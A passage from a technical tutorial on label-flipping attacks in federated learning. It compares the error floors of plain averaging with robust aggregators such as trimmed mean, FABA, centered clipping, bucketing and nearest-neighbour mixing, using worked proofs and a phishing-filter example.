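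Real workers' data also differs in its features. The Nazario and CSIRO email collections both contain only phishing emails, so their class proportions are identical, but their vocabularies differ. Nguyen and colleagues recommend dividing data by its real owners where possible, as in the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, which groups characters by writer. They warn that a Dirichlet split with a fixed parameter leaves out uneven worker sizes and workers that drop out, so it can make training look more accurate and stable than it would be in deployment.

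In the papers covered by one literature review, the Dirichlet parameter ranged from 0.01 to 10,000. The review classes values up to 0.1 as extreme differences between workers' data and values from 100 upwards as nearly identical data. Peng and colleagues set the parameter, β, to 1 for their mild case and vary it from 5 down to 0.01 in a separate experiment.

### Why ξ and A have the same order with one class per worker

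The case for plain averaging under label poisoning depends on A not being much larger than ξ. Peng and colleagues prove that A is at most a constant times ξ for softmax regression with one class per worker.

Let M be the largest norm of any worker's average feature vector. The previous section's argument for A ≤ 2√K·M does not depend on the labels, so it also shows that ξ ≤ 2√K·M. These upper limits do not constrain the ratio of A to ξ, so the proof also needs a lower limit on ξ.

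Since ξ covers every parameter setting, it is enough to consider one convenient setting, with all the parameters at zero. The model then gives every class the probability 1/K. If an honest worker's samples all belong to class k, which no other honest worker has, block k of its gradient is −(1 − 1/K)·ā, where ā is the worker's average feature vector. For every other honest worker, block k is +1/K times that worker's own average feature vector.

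Subtracting the honest average from this worker's block leaves −(1 − 1/R)(1 − 1/K)·ā, minus a sum of the other workers' non-negative vectors. Nothing can cancel, because every term has the same sign. Choosing the honest worker with the longest average feature vector gives

ξ ≥ (1 − 1/R)(1 − 1/K)·M,

provided that the poisoned workers' average feature vectors are no longer than the longest honest one.

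With R = 9 and K = 10, the upper limit on A is about 6.3·M and the lower limit on ξ is 0.8·M, so the proof allows A to be nearly eight times ξ. Error floors depend on the squares of these quantities, and the proof allows those to differ by a factor of 62.5.

A closer calculation reduces the limit on A. Block k of a worker's gradient is the average of pₖ·a over the worker's samples, minus the part of ā that comes from samples labelled k. Both vectors are non-negative, so the squared length of their difference is at most the sum of their squared lengths. Over all K blocks, the vectors of each kind add up to ā, and because they are non-negative, their squared lengths add up to at most ‖ā‖². The length of the whole gradient is therefore at most √2·‖ā‖, for any number of classes and any labels. The limit on A becomes 2√2·M, or about 2.8·M, which is at most 3.5 times ξ, though the squares can still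 differ by a factor of 12.5.

Finding where a real problem falls in this range requires measurement. Peng and colleagues computed the smallest ξ and A that fitted the gradients in their training runs. The runs trained softmax regression and a two-layer network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with both static and dynamic flipping. In each case ξ was smallest for the random split, larger for the Dirichlet split, and largest with one class per worker, where it came close to A. For the two networks these measurements are the only evidence, because the proof covers only softmax regression. All the runs used image data, and the ratio between ξ and A could differ for email.

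### When the honest workers agree

When honest workers have identical data, ξ is zero but A generally is not. In the earlier one-parameter example, the nine honest workers had identical data, so ξ was zero, but A was 2.

Even when honest workers have different data, a model with enough parameters may be able to fit all their samples at once. Their gradients then all approach zero, even though they were far apart when training began. The uniform measure ξ still includes those early differences. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this situation by setting G to zero, so that the spread is at most B²·‖∇f(x)‖² and is zero wherever the honest gradient ∇f(x) is zero.

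Under this condition, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with a suitable robust aggregator has no error floor, even when some workers send arbitrary messages. As training goes on, the honest messages move closer together, which makes false ones easier to distinguish. The aggregator has to adjust to this shrinking spread without taking its size as an input. The proof also requires B² < 1/(60·c·δ), where c is a constant of the aggregator. With one attacker among ten workers (δ = 0.1) and c = 1, B² has to be below about 0.17. In an experiment on MNIST, they found that B² fell as they widened the network's layers.

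Plain averaging has no such guarantee, because a poisoned worker's gradient is usually not zero at the point where the honest workers' gradients are. The exception is a network large enough to memorise the false labels as well. Every gradient can then approach zero, including the poisoned worker's, and the honest objective has no error left. But the model has still learned the false labels and may apply them to new emails. The gradients cannot all approach zero if an honest worker holds one of the mislabelled emails with its true label, because no model can fit both labels.

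The limit on B is hard to meet if a network can fit some honest workers but not others. Suppose that at some parameter setting a network fits eight of nine honest workers perfectly, so their gradients are zero, while the ninth has gradient g. The honest average is then g/9, and the mean squared distance from it is 8·‖g‖²/81, eight times the squared length of the average. B² must therefore be at least 8 when G is zero. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error against arbitrary messages once the attackers' share reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is one worker in ten when B² = 8. A large network can easily recognise eight digits and fail on a ninth, so having enough parameters does not ensure a small B when each digit is on only one worker.

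Honest workers therefore need to overlap in what their data can teach the model. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) states this requirement in terms of the minima of the workers' losses rather than their gradients. In the notation used here, with at most W − R faulty workers, the losses are *redundant* if every group of R workers has the same best parameters as each of its subgroups of at least 2R − W workers. For ten workers with one faulty, leaving out any one of the nine honest workers must not change the best parameters. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm can recover the exact honest minimum, whatever the faulty workers send, if and only if this condition holds.

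Redundancy can hold even when ξ is infinite. For example, if least-squares workers have the gradients x − 1 and 4(x − 1), the difference between these gradients grows without limit as x increases, but every worker's loss is smallest at x = 1, so any group of them has the same best parameter.

Liu and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which leaving workers out may move the minimum by up to a distance ε. In the example with eight workers at 0 and one at 9, the honest minimum is at x = 1. Leaving out the outlier moves it to 0, and leaving out any other worker moves it to 1.125, so ε = 1. Liu and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than ε, and that an error of 2ε is achievable. The algorithm in their proof compares all possible groups of workers, which is too slow to be practical.

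Exact redundancy holds when all the workers' data come from the same distribution and each loss is an average over all of it. Liu and colleagues note that this is rare in practice, and finite random samples satisfy redundancy only approximately. When each worker has data for only one digit, redundancy fails badly, because the best parameters for eight digits can be useless for the ninth.

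## The error left by averaging and by robust aggregation

If the server simply averages the workers' messages, the error floor is at most δ²A², where A is the disturbance, however large the heterogeneity ξ is. If it uses a robust aggregator, the floor is at most ρ²ξ², however large A is.

### From one round's error to the floor

Suppose the workers use full gradients. Let m be the server's combined message in some round and ∇f the honest gradient at the current parameters. Smoothness limits the honest loss after the step:

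f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − γ·⟨∇f, m⟩ + (L/2)·γ²·‖m‖².

Here ⟨∇f, m⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. Expanding ‖m − ∇f‖² and rearranging gives

−⟨∇f, m⟩ = ½‖m − ∇f‖² − ½‖∇f‖² − ½‖m‖².

After substitution, the terms in ‖m‖² add up to −(γ/2)·(1 − Lγ)·‖m‖². This is never positive when γ ≤ 1/L, so the inequality still holds without it:

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (γ/2)·‖∇f‖² + (γ/2)·‖m − ∇f‖².

The honest loss therefore falls in every round where the honest gradient is longer than the aggregation error, m − ∇f. If that error never exceeds b, summing over all rounds gives the floor b² stated in the first section.

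The plain average gives weight 1 − δ to the honest average and weight δ to g̃, the average of the poisoned gradients. Its error is

m − ∇f = (1 − δ)·∇f + δ·g̃ − ∇f = δ·(g̃ − ∇f).

This is an equality, and the distance between g̃ and ∇f is at most A, so the floor is at most δ²A². The error depends on the honest gradients only through their average, so how much they disagree doesn't affect it. In the one-parameter example, the formula gives 0.04, exactly the squared gradient at which training stopped. With several poisoned workers, the error can be smaller than δA because their gradients may partly cancel.

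For a robust aggregator, the definition of ρ limits the error to ρξ, so the floor is at most ρ²ξ². Since that definition allows any poisoned messages, this guarantee also covers model poisoning, which the guarantee for averaging does not.

### Sampling noise and momentum

Peng and colleagues prove the corresponding results for workers that draw one sample per round and send their momentum. The expected squared honest gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

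15·ρ²ξ² + terms that vanish as T grows, for a robust aggregator, and

15·δ²A² + terms that vanish as T grows, for averaging.

The vanishing terms shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. The constant 15 comes from the proof, where splitting each squared distance into noise and real disagreement gives a factor of three, and bounding how far the honest momentum can be from the current gradient gives a factor of five. In the one-parameter example, training with momentum and full gradients still settles at a squared gradient of 0.04, not at 15 times that. The constant is the same in both results, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

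The coefficient α determines how much sampling noise momentum removes. If a single-sample gradient has variance σ², the variance of a worker's momentum settles at about α/(2 − α) times σ², which is one nineteenth of σ² when α = 0.1. The theorems set α = 8Lγ, with a step size γ that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so longer training uses heavier averaging and the noise disappears from the bound. With α fixed at 0.1, as in the experiments of Peng and colleagues, some noise stays in the bound.

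Without momentum, their analysis leaves error floors of order ρ²(σ² + ξ²) for robust aggregation and δ²(σ² + A²) for averaging. The δ²σ² term for averaging is avoidable. The noise in a plain average has mean zero, so it does not push training in a consistent direction, and a standard analysis gives a floor of δ²A² plus Lγσ²/W. The last term vanishes as the step size γ shrinks, even without momentum. A robust aggregator can turn the same noise into a consistent error. For example, a median ignores a rare large gradient every time one appears, although the honest average depends on it.

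### Three robust aggregators

With **trimmed mean**, the server sorts the W numbers it received for each parameter, discards the W − R largest and the W − R smallest, and averages the rest. With one poisoned worker among ten, it averages the middle eight. A poisoned number can survive the trimming only if it lies within the range of the honest numbers, so it is no farther from the honest average than the farthest honest number. The trimming also removes honest numbers. Taking both effects into account, the error is at most 3δ/(1 − 2δ) times the largest distance between an honest number and the honest average for that parameter.

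A different honest worker may be the farthest one for each parameter, so going from single parameters to whole vectors costs an extra factor. Peng and colleagues prove

ρ = 3δ/(1 − 2δ) · min(√D, √R), for δ < ½,

where D is the number of parameters. For nearly every practical model D is larger than R, so the factor is √R.

A simple case shows that some such factor is necessary. Suppose each of nine honest workers sends a vector with a 1 in a position of its own and 0 everywhere else, while the poisoned worker sends only zeros. In every position, trimmed mean discards the single 1, so its output is zero. The honest average has 1/9 in each of nine positions, so its length is 1/3, which is also the error. Every honest message lies 0.94 from that average, so the error is 35% of the spread. The poisoned worker did nothing to cause this error. Trimmed mean discarded every nonzero value because only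 one worker sent it, which is a serious flaw when each worker holds a different digit.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, avoid the extra factor by using the constant κ, which is based on the mean squared distance. For trimmed mean they prove

κ = 6δ/(1 − 2δ) · (1 + δ/(1 − 2δ)).

**FABA** works with whole messages. The server averages all of them, discards the one farthest from the average, averages what is left and repeats until R messages remain. Poisoned messages that lie far away pull the average towards them, but as a minority they cannot pull it far enough to make the honest messages the more distant ones. FABA therefore discards an honest message only while the poisoned messages' average is fairly close to the honest one. Peng and colleagues derive

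ρ = 2δ/(1 − 3δ), for δ < ⅓.

**Centered clipping** keeps every message. The server starts from a guess v of the honest average and computes each message's difference from v. It shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, then adds the average of all the differences to v. If τ is so large that no difference is shortened, the result is the plain average.

Let h be the largest distance of an honest message from the honest average. Peng and colleagues prove ρ = √(24δ) for a single clipping step if δ < ½, v lies within h of the honest average, and τ = 2h·√((1 − δ)/δ). With one poisoned worker in ten, τ is 6h. A server that ignored all the messages and returned v would have ρ = 1, because v lies within h of the honest average. The proven constant is larger than that once more than one worker in 24 is poisoned.

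A shorter argument gives a smaller constant under the same assumption about v. Every honest message lies within 2h of v, so clipping with a radius τ of at least 2h doesn't change any of them. All the error then comes from the poisoned messages, which have weight δ and lie within τ + h of the honest average after clipping. With τ = 2h, this gives ρ = 3δ. Even with the larger radius used by Peng and colleagues, the argument gives ρ = 0.7 when one worker in ten is poisoned, compared with 1.55 from their formula.

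All three aggregators need information that the server lacks. Trimmed mean and FABA need the number of poisoned workers or an upper limit on it, while clipping needs h and a good starting guess. Karimireddy and colleagues say that setting the clipping radius automatically is an important open question. In their experiments they used a radius of 10/(1 − β), where β is the weight on the old momentum, and found it worked well.

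### How small ρ can be

Suppose a server receives nine 0s and one 1 from ten workers, one of which is poisoned. If the poisoned worker sent the 1, the honest messages are all 0, so an aggregator with any finite ρ must output 0. If the poisoned worker sent one of the 0s instead, the server receives the same messages and the aggregator still outputs 0, but the honest average is 1/9. The honest message farthest from that average is the 1, at a distance of 8/9, so the error is one eighth of the largest honest distance. No aggregator can therefore have ρ below 0.125 when one worker in ten is poisoned.

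The same argument with W − R ones and R zeros gives the limit that Peng and colleagues prove for every robust aggregator:

ρ ≥ min{δ/(1 − 2δ), 1}.

When half or more of the workers are poisoned, no finite ρ is possible, because the poisoned workers can all send the same wrong value and the server has no honest majority to rely on. This limits how well a server can estimate the honest average in one round. The next section uses a related argument to show a limit on the error of the whole training run.

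Averaging has no finite ρ, even if only one worker is poisoned. If nine honest workers send 0 and one poisoned worker sends 1, the average is 0.1. The honest messages have no spread, so no finite multiple of their spread can bound this error.

### One poisoned worker in ten

Averaging has the lower guaranteed error when δA is less than ρξ, that is, when A/ξ is below ρ/δ. The table shows this comparison for ten workers, one of them poisoned, with full gradients and a model with at least nine parameters.

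| Rule | ρ | Guaranteed floor | Averaging's guarantee is better if A/ξ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | none | 0.01·A² | |
| FABA | 0.29 | 0.08·ξ² | 2.9 |
| Trimmed mean, bound of Peng and colleagues | 1.13 | 1.27·ξ² | 11.3 |
| Trimmed mean, bound of Allouah and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.84·ξ² | 9.2 |
| Centered clipping, bound of Peng and colleagues | 1.55 | 2.40·ξ² | 15.5 |
| Centered clipping with τ = 2h | 0.30 | 0.09·ξ² | 3.0 |
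| Smallest ρ that any aggregator could have | 0.125 | 0.016·ξ² | 1.25 |

If A equals ξ, averaging's guaranteed floor is about eight times lower than FABA's and 240 times lower than the one Peng and colleagues prove for clipping. It is also below the last row, so no robust aggregator could have a guarantee of the form ρ²ξ² that is better than averaging's. This holds for every δ below one half, because the smallest possible ρ is always greater than δ.

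The previous section showed that A is at most 3.5 times ξ for softmax regression with one digit per worker. This bound is enough to show that averaging's guarantee is better than the published ones for trimmed mean and clipping. It is not enough for the comparison with FABA, which depends on the measured values, where A was close to ξ.

### Is averaging "more robust"?

Peng and colleagues state in their abstract that averaging is "more robust than the state-of-the-art robust aggregators in theory" when data are sufficiently heterogeneous. They compare upper bounds on the error. A smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller error, and these bounds are not equally tight. Averaging's error in a round is exactly δ times the distance between the average of the poisoned workers' messages and the average of the honest workers' messages. The bound for a robust aggregator allows for the worst messages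 anyone could send, including many that false labels could not produce.

Suppose one of ten workers is poisoned, and in some round the farthest honest gradient lies at distance 1 from the honest average and the poisoned gradient at distance d. The average of all ten gradients lies 0.1·d from the honest average, in the direction of the poisoned gradient. The poisoned gradient is then 0.9·d from the overall average, and no honest gradient is more than 1 + 0.1·d from it. FABA discards the gradient farthest from the overall average, so if d is above 1.25, it always discards the poisoned gradient and makes no error, whereas averaging makes an error of 0.1·d.

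If d is below 1.25, FABA may discard an honest gradient and keep the poisoned one. Its error is then one ninth of the distance between those two gradients, and this error can be as large as 0.25. Averaging's error is at most 0.125.

Now suppose d is 2 in every round. Averaging has the lower error bound in the table, 0.2 against FABA's 0.29, but FABA's actual error is zero. Averaging actually does better than FABA only when the poisoned gradients lie among the honest ones or not far outside them. Uneven data make that more likely by spreading out the honest gradients.

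When honest workers have identical data, the order reverses, and robust aggregation leaves less error than averaging. With full gradients, the robust floor is zero, while averaging still has a floor of δ²A², as in the one-parameter example. Peng and colleagues saw the same reversal in softmax regression on digit images divided randomly among workers, where averaging had the lowest accuracy of the aggregation rules they tried.

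The paper's summary table gives a lower floor for trimmed mean than its proof supports. The table lists the floor as being of order δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)², omitting the factor of √R in ρ, which would multiply the floor by R. The earlier case can be extended to 99 honest workers, each with a 1 in its own position, and one poisoned worker that sends zeros. Trimmed mean's squared error is then 1/98 of the squared spread, or about 0.010, while the formula 9δ²/(1 − 2δ)², which omits the factor, would allow less than 0.001. In the worst case, trimmed mean's squared error shrinks only in proportion to δ, so it does not match averaging's δ² when few workers are poisoned.

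For clipping, the table errs in the other direction and overstates the floor. It lists a floor of order δξ², which shows averaging as better by a factor of δ. With a radius of 2h in each round and a good starting guess, clipping's floor is at most 9δ²ξ², the same order as averaging's floor when A is close to ξ. The gap in the table comes from the looser proof and the larger radius.

The choice of ξ to measure spread also affects the comparison. In the earlier example with eight honest workers at 0 and one at 9, ξ² is 64 but the mean squared distance ζ² is only 8. For trimmed mean, Peng and colleagues' bound would give a floor of 81, while Allouah and colleagues' bound would give 6.75. If A equals ξ, averaging's guaranteed floor is 0.64, which is lower than the first by a factor of about 127 and lower than the second by a factor of about 11.

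Peng and colleagues also call averaging's error *order-optimal* for every poisoned share δ below 1, as long as A is of the same order as ξ. This means that no rule can improve on averaging's worst case by more than a constant factor. The error itself can still be large. If nine of the ten workers in the one-parameter example are poisoned instead of one, averaging settles at x = −0.8, close to the poisoned workers' minimum, and the squared honest gradient rises from 0.04 to 3.24. The guarantee is of little use in such cases, because the model has learned mostly from false labels.

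### Reducing the spread before aggregating

Robust aggregators can go wrong on uneven data even when no worker is poisoned. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, each worker sends either +1 or −1. With 51 of one and 50 of the other, the average is almost zero, but the median is +1 or −1. Two other well-known rules, Krum and the geometric median, also return +1 or −1. Krum selects the single message closest to its nearest neighbours, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages.

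*Bucketing*, the remedy of Karimireddy and colleagues, brings the messages closer together before robust aggregation. The server shuffles the messages, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and passes the averages to the robust aggregator. In the example with +1 and −1, about half of all random pairs contain one of each and average to 0, so the median of the pair averages is almost always 0.

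Averaging messages in groups of s workers reduces the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of s. But one poisoned message contaminates its whole group, so the contaminated share can also rise by a factor of s. With ten workers in pairs, one poisoned worker affects one group in five. Bucketing ranges from robust aggregation at s = 1, where the server only shuffles the messages, to plain averaging at s = W, where there is a single group.

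Karimireddy and colleagues choose s so that the contaminated share is close to the maximum the aggregator tolerates. For Krum, that maximum is just under a quarter, so workers can be grouped in pairs when one in ten is poisoned. With this choice, they prove an error floor of order δζ² for Krum and the geometric median, even against workers that send arbitrary messages. For the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately, their bound on the aggregation error also grows with the number of parameters.

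These guarantees hold on average over the random shuffles. Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky shuffle can leave the groups as far apart as the original messages, and that this randomness remains even when every worker sends its full gradient. Their alternative, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, is deterministic. The server replaces each message with the average of the R messages closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust aggregator to the results.

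With one poisoned worker in ten, mixing replaces each message with the average of all the messages except the one farthest from it. If the nine honest messages are close together and the poisoned one is far away, every honest message becomes the exact honest average, and the poisoned message becomes an average of itself and eight honest ones. Mixing thus also moves the messages towards a plain average, although each average omits the most distant message. It requires extra computation because the server has to compare every pair of messages.

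Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes an aggregator's constant from κ to at most

κ′ = 8δ/(1 − δ) · (κ + 1).

This is a large theoretical improvement for rules such as Krum and the geometric median, whose κ stays above a fixed level even when very few workers are poisoned. With one poisoned worker in 100, Krum's constant falls from 6.1 to at most 0.57. With one in ten, however, the formula gives larger constants: Krum's goes from 6.75 to 6.89, the geometric median's from 5.1 to 5.4, and trimmed mean's from 0.84 to 1.64.

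Mixing can help in practice even where the formula shows no benefit. When four of 17 workers flipped labels on very uneven digit data, mixing raised trimmed mean's best accuracy from 37% to 95%, compared with 70% for bucketing. Allouah and colleagues suspect that analyzing average rather than worst cases would explain such gains. They report results for plain averaging only without an attack, so their results cannot be used to compare it with mixing under label poisoning.

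Their analysis also shows that, with full gradients, the server can find a good model by returning the one from the round in which the combined message was shortest. The squared length of the honest gradient at that model is at most 4κζ² plus a term proportional to 1/T. Bounds on the average over all rounds do not identify which model is good.

### When distances grow with the gradient

Both ξ and ζ can be infinite, as they are in many regression problems, and the floors above are then infinite too. Ruan and colleagues replace the fixed limit with the (G, B) condition from the previous section. With full gradients, the effect follows from the same descent inequality. The squared aggregation error is now at most κ·(G² + B²·‖∇f‖²), so part of it is proportional to the squared honest gradient. Moving that part to the other side gives

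floor = κG² / (1 − κB²).

The formula requires κB² to be below 1. With one poisoned worker in ten, trimmed mean has a κ of 0.84, so B² must be below about 1.2. No aggregator can have a κ below δ/(1 − 2δ), which is 1/8 in this case, so none can have a guarantee of this kind once B² reaches 8. By the earlier result on arbitrary messages, 8 is also the value of B² at which one attacker in ten makes a bounded error impossible to guarantee.

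For workers that sample their data, Ruan and colleagues prove floors of the same form, up to constant factors and with a stricter limit on κB². Without momentum, the floor also contains a noise term of order κσ²/(1 − κB²). They show that neither term can be improved when only κ is known about the aggregator. To prove this, they construct an aggregator that makes the largest error its κ allows, in a harmful direction, in every round. Trimmed mean and FABA may do much better than this aggregator, so the result does not show how they compare with averaging.

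Robust aggregation can also introduce error when no worker is poisoned. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2025 result about aggregators built to withstand b bad workers out of n. When all n workers are honest, such an aggregator's worst-case squared error in computing the average of their messages is at least b/(n − b) times the messages' mean squared distance from that average. This factor is one ninth for an aggregator that guards against one worker in ten. Plain averaging has no such error.

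Averaging's guarantee can be extended in the same way, because the error can be finite even when A is infinite. Suppose nine honest workers in a regression problem have the gradient x − 1, and a poisoned worker with a larger feature and a false price has the gradient 4(x + 1). The distance between the two gradients grows without limit as x increases, so A and the floor δ²A² are infinite. Yet the average of the ten gradients is 1.3x − 0.5, and training settles at x ≈ 0.38, where the squared honest gradient is about 0.38. The error stays finite because the distance between the gradients grows only three times as fast as the honest gradient, and averaging multiplies that distance by one tenth.

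## Why no aggregation rule can remove the error

The lower limit on ρ applies to a single round. Over a whole run, a server might hope to do better by watching how each worker behaves, or by using a rule that nobody has invented yet. Peng and colleagues prove that there is a limit here too. For any rule that does not know which workers are honest, there are training problems in which the squared honest gradient, averaged over the run, is at least

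δ²·min{A², ξ²} / 8.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the server but have different correct answers.

### One outlier, two explanations

The phishing email from earlier contains "account" three times and "password" four times. Suppose ten organisations train a filter, and every email they hold has these word counts. Nine label their emails as phishing, and the tenth labels its emails as legitimate.

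A hacker may have relabelled the tenth organisation's emails. The other nine organisations are then the honest workers, all nine hold phishing emails, and the honest loss is lowest when the filter gives such an email a phishing probability of 1. But the tenth organisation could be a bank whose real password notices use the same words, while one of the other nine has falsely labelled genuine notices as phishing. Eight of the nine honest workers then hold phishing emails, and the honest loss is lowest at a probability of 8/9.

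In both cases, the server receives the same ten gradients in every round, so it ends up with the same filter. Any probability this filter gives is wrong in at least one case.

Karimireddy and colleagues similarly argue that the server should ignore a strange update if it comes from an attacker, but that the update is a valuable source of specialised information if it comes from an honest worker with unrepresentative data. An honest minority and a poisoned one can send exactly the same updates, because each worker computes its gradient from the labels it holds, whether or not they are true.

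### The proof

Peng and colleagues use two loss functions that are simpler than a spam filter's. Let c be the smaller of A and ξ, and let x₁ and x₂ be the model's first two parameters. A worker whose samples all have label 1 has the loss f₁, and a worker whose samples all have label 2 has the loss f₂:

f₁(x) = (1 − δ)·(c/√2)·x₁ + (L/2)·‖x‖²

f₂(x) = (1 − δ)·(c/√2)·x₂ + (L/2)·‖x‖²

As in softmax regression, changing the label changes only a linear term. R workers have the loss f₁, and the other W − R, the outliers, have the loss f₂.

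**If the outliers are poisoned**, every honest worker has the loss f₁. The first two entries of the honest gradient are

(c/√2)·(1 − δ, 0) + L·(x₁, x₂).

**If the outliers are honest**, the poisoned workers are W − R of those with the loss f₁. The outliers now make up a share δ/(1 − δ) of the honest workers, so the same two entries are

(c/√2)·(1 − 2δ, δ) + L·(x₁, x₂).

The remaining entries are identical in both cases. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels the terms in L and leaves (c/√2)·(δ, −δ), which has length δc = δ·min{A, ξ}. The two honest gradients therefore differ by this amount at every parameter setting.

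Both cases must also stay within the limits on heterogeneity and disturbance. The gradients of f₁ and f₂ are (1 − δ)c apart. If the outliers are poisoned, the heterogeneity is zero and the disturbance is (1 − δ)c. If they are honest, their gradients are (1 − 2δ)c from the honest average, and the gradients of all the other workers, including the poisoned ones, are δc from it. None of these distances exceeds c, so none exceeds A or ξ.

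Two vectors that are δc apart cannot both be shorter than δc/2, so in every round the squared honest gradient is at least δ²c²/4 in at least one of the cases. The worse case may change from round to round, so Peng and colleagues add the two squared gradients. The sum is at least δ²c²/4 in every round, so the two averages over the run also add up to at least δ²c²/4. At least one of those averages is therefore at least half of that, or δ²c²/8.

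That last step makes the bound smaller than necessary by a factor of two. For any two vectors, the sum of the squared lengths is at least half the squared distance between them. The sum is therefore at least δ²c²/2, which raises the bound to δ²c²/4.

Randomness does not help the server. A rule that shuffles the workers, as bucketing does, produces the same distribution of models in both cases, so the inequality holds on average over the shuffles. More rounds or richer messages would not help either, because the server would receive the same collection of functions in both cases even if every worker sent its complete loss function.

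The argument also applies to softmax regression. In the email example, a false label shifts a worker's gradient by about 7.07, as before. The share of honest workers' labels that are "legitimate" is zero in one case and one ninth in the other, so the honest gradients in the two cases differ by 0.79 throughout training. The squared honest gradient must therefore be at least 0.15 in one of the cases.

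When more than half the workers are poisoned, the construction must change because outliers outnumber honest workers. It is enough for all the honest workers to have f₁ in one case and f₂ in the other. They then agree with each other in both cases, so ξ does not restrict the losses, and the two gradients can be a distance A apart. The error is therefore at least A²/4, even when ξ is zero. Averaging's floor of δ²A² is at most four times this bound.

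### Ten workers, one of them poisoned

Let A and ξ both be 10. The first two entries of the honest gradient are L times the parameters plus (6.36, 0) if the outlier is poisoned, or plus (5.66, 0.71) if it is honest. The difference, (0.71, −0.71), has length 1. The bound of Peng and colleagues is 0.125, and the sharper version is 0.25.

The table shows the squared honest gradient at the point where training settles, using full gradients.

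| What the server does | Outlier is poisoned | Outlier is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Discards the outlier, as FABA and trimmed mean do | 0 | 1 |
| Averages all ten messages | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Stops halfway between the two honest minima | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Discarding the outlier gives no error if it is poisoned and the largest error in the table if it is honest. Averaging is nearly right if the outlier is honest, because its weight of one tenth is close to the one ninth it should have. The halfway rule has the smallest worst-case error for this pair of cases, but a server could apply it only if it knew that these were the two possibilities.

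The factor 1 − δ in the losses can be dropped if at most half the workers are poisoned. Both cases still respect the limits, and the bound rises from 0.25 to 0.31. Averaging's guaranteed floor for A = 10 is 1. When one worker in ten is poisoned and A equals ξ, no rule can therefore have a worst-case error more than about 3.2 times smaller than averaging's guarantee.

The bound is far less informative about averaging when A is much larger than ξ. If A is still 10 but ξ is 1, the bound of Peng and colleagues falls to 0.00125, while averaging's guarantee remains 1 and FABA's is 0.08. The theorem therefore allows a robust aggregator to do much better than averaging when honest workers are similar.

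The bound is also set by the hardest problems that fit the given A and ξ, so a server might have a smaller error on a particular dataset with those values. But no rule can guarantee an error below the bound unless it uses further information about the problem.

### Why earlier bounds look larger

Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved that attackers who may send anything can force the squared honest gradient up to δζ²/4. Because δ is less than one, δζ² looks much larger than δ²ξ². With one poisoned worker in 100, δ is 0.01 and δ² is 0.0001.

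Their proof also uses outliers that could be either honest workers or attackers. A share δ of the workers has the loss (μ/2)x² − (ζ/√δ)·x, and the rest have the loss (μ/2)x². Either all the workers are honest, or the outliers are attackers who imitate workers with that first loss. The outliers' gradients lie d = ζ/√δ from the other workers' gradients and shift the average by δd = √δ·ζ. The square of half that shift is δζ²/4.

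The same quantity is also δ²d²/4. When a small share δ of honest workers lies at distance d from the others, the largest distance from the average, ξ, is about d. The mean squared distance, ζ², is only about δd², because most workers are close to the average. Hence

δζ² ≈ δ·(δd²) = δ²d² ≈ δ²ξ².

The two bounds use different measures of the same outliers. In the ten-worker example with an honest outlier, the outlier lies 8 from the honest average and the other eight honest workers lie 1 from it, so ξ = 8 and ζ² = 8. The two expressions are then close, with δζ² = 0.8 and δ²ξ² = 0.64.

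A later bound by Allouah and colleagues, in *Robust Distributed Learning*, fits this example exactly. For a fixed limit on the spread, their bound on the squared honest gradient is

¼ · δ/(1 − 2δ) · ζ².

With δ = 0.1 and ζ² = 8, it equals 0.25, the error of the halfway rule in the table.

The bounds no longer match when the honest workers are all about equally far from their average. Suppose A, ξ and ζ are all 1, with one poisoned worker in ten. The formula of Karimireddy and colleagues gives 0.025, while averaging guarantees a floor of 0.01. These results are compatible because the formula's hard case with ζ = 1 contains an outlier 3.2 away from the other workers, which makes A 3.2 and ξ about 2.8. Limiting A and ξ to 1 excludes that case. For label poisoning, where A is often finite, the bound in terms of ξ and A is more informative.

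The earlier theorems allow attackers to send arbitrary messages, but the attackers in these proofs behave exactly like workers with unusual data. False labels can sometimes produce the same behavior.

### What the server would have to know about the workers

The proof assumes that the rule is *identity-invariant*, meaning its output does not change if the workers' losses stay the same but different workers are honest. Peng and colleagues note that all practical algorithms satisfy this assumption, which excludes only "omniscient" algorithms that are given the identities of the workers with poisoned data.

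The condition still lets the server use each worker's history. A stricter condition in earlier work required that the result stay the same even if the server shuffled the messages in every round. Ruan and colleagues report that rules meeting the stricter condition have an unavoidable error of order δσ² from sampling noise. Momentum overcomes that limit because each worker's message includes information from its earlier rounds. It cannot overcome the limit discussed here, because the workers' histories are the same in both cases.

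Knowing that some workers are honest may not help either. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues point out that a server has no message it can rely on, whereas an honest participant in a network without a server can compare other messages with its own. But suppose the server learned that eight particular workers out of ten were honest. If those eight and the ninth all have the loss f₁ and the tenth has f₂, the server still can't tell whether the ninth or the tenth is poisoned, so the bound is unchanged.

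The server needs information about the outlier itself. A record of the tenth account's labels on an earlier task might be enough, if those labels had been independently checked. Verifying that the account belongs to a real bank would not be enough, because real banks can hold wrong labels too.

### Clean data at the server

A server that has its own correctly labelled examples can use them to check the workers' messages, instead of only comparing the messages with each other. Methods such as FLTrust use this check to give each worker a trust score. Ruan and colleagues describe this class of methods but leave it out of their theory because such data are often unavailable. Peng and colleagues mention another defence against label poisoning, which uses a clean validation set to find and exclude samples with flipped labels, but they object that such a set raises privacy concerns.

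The proof fails if the server has clean data of its own, because those examples can differ between the two cases. In the email example, correctly labelled messages with the disputed word counts would all be phishing if there is a hacker, but about one in nine would be legitimate if the bank is honest.

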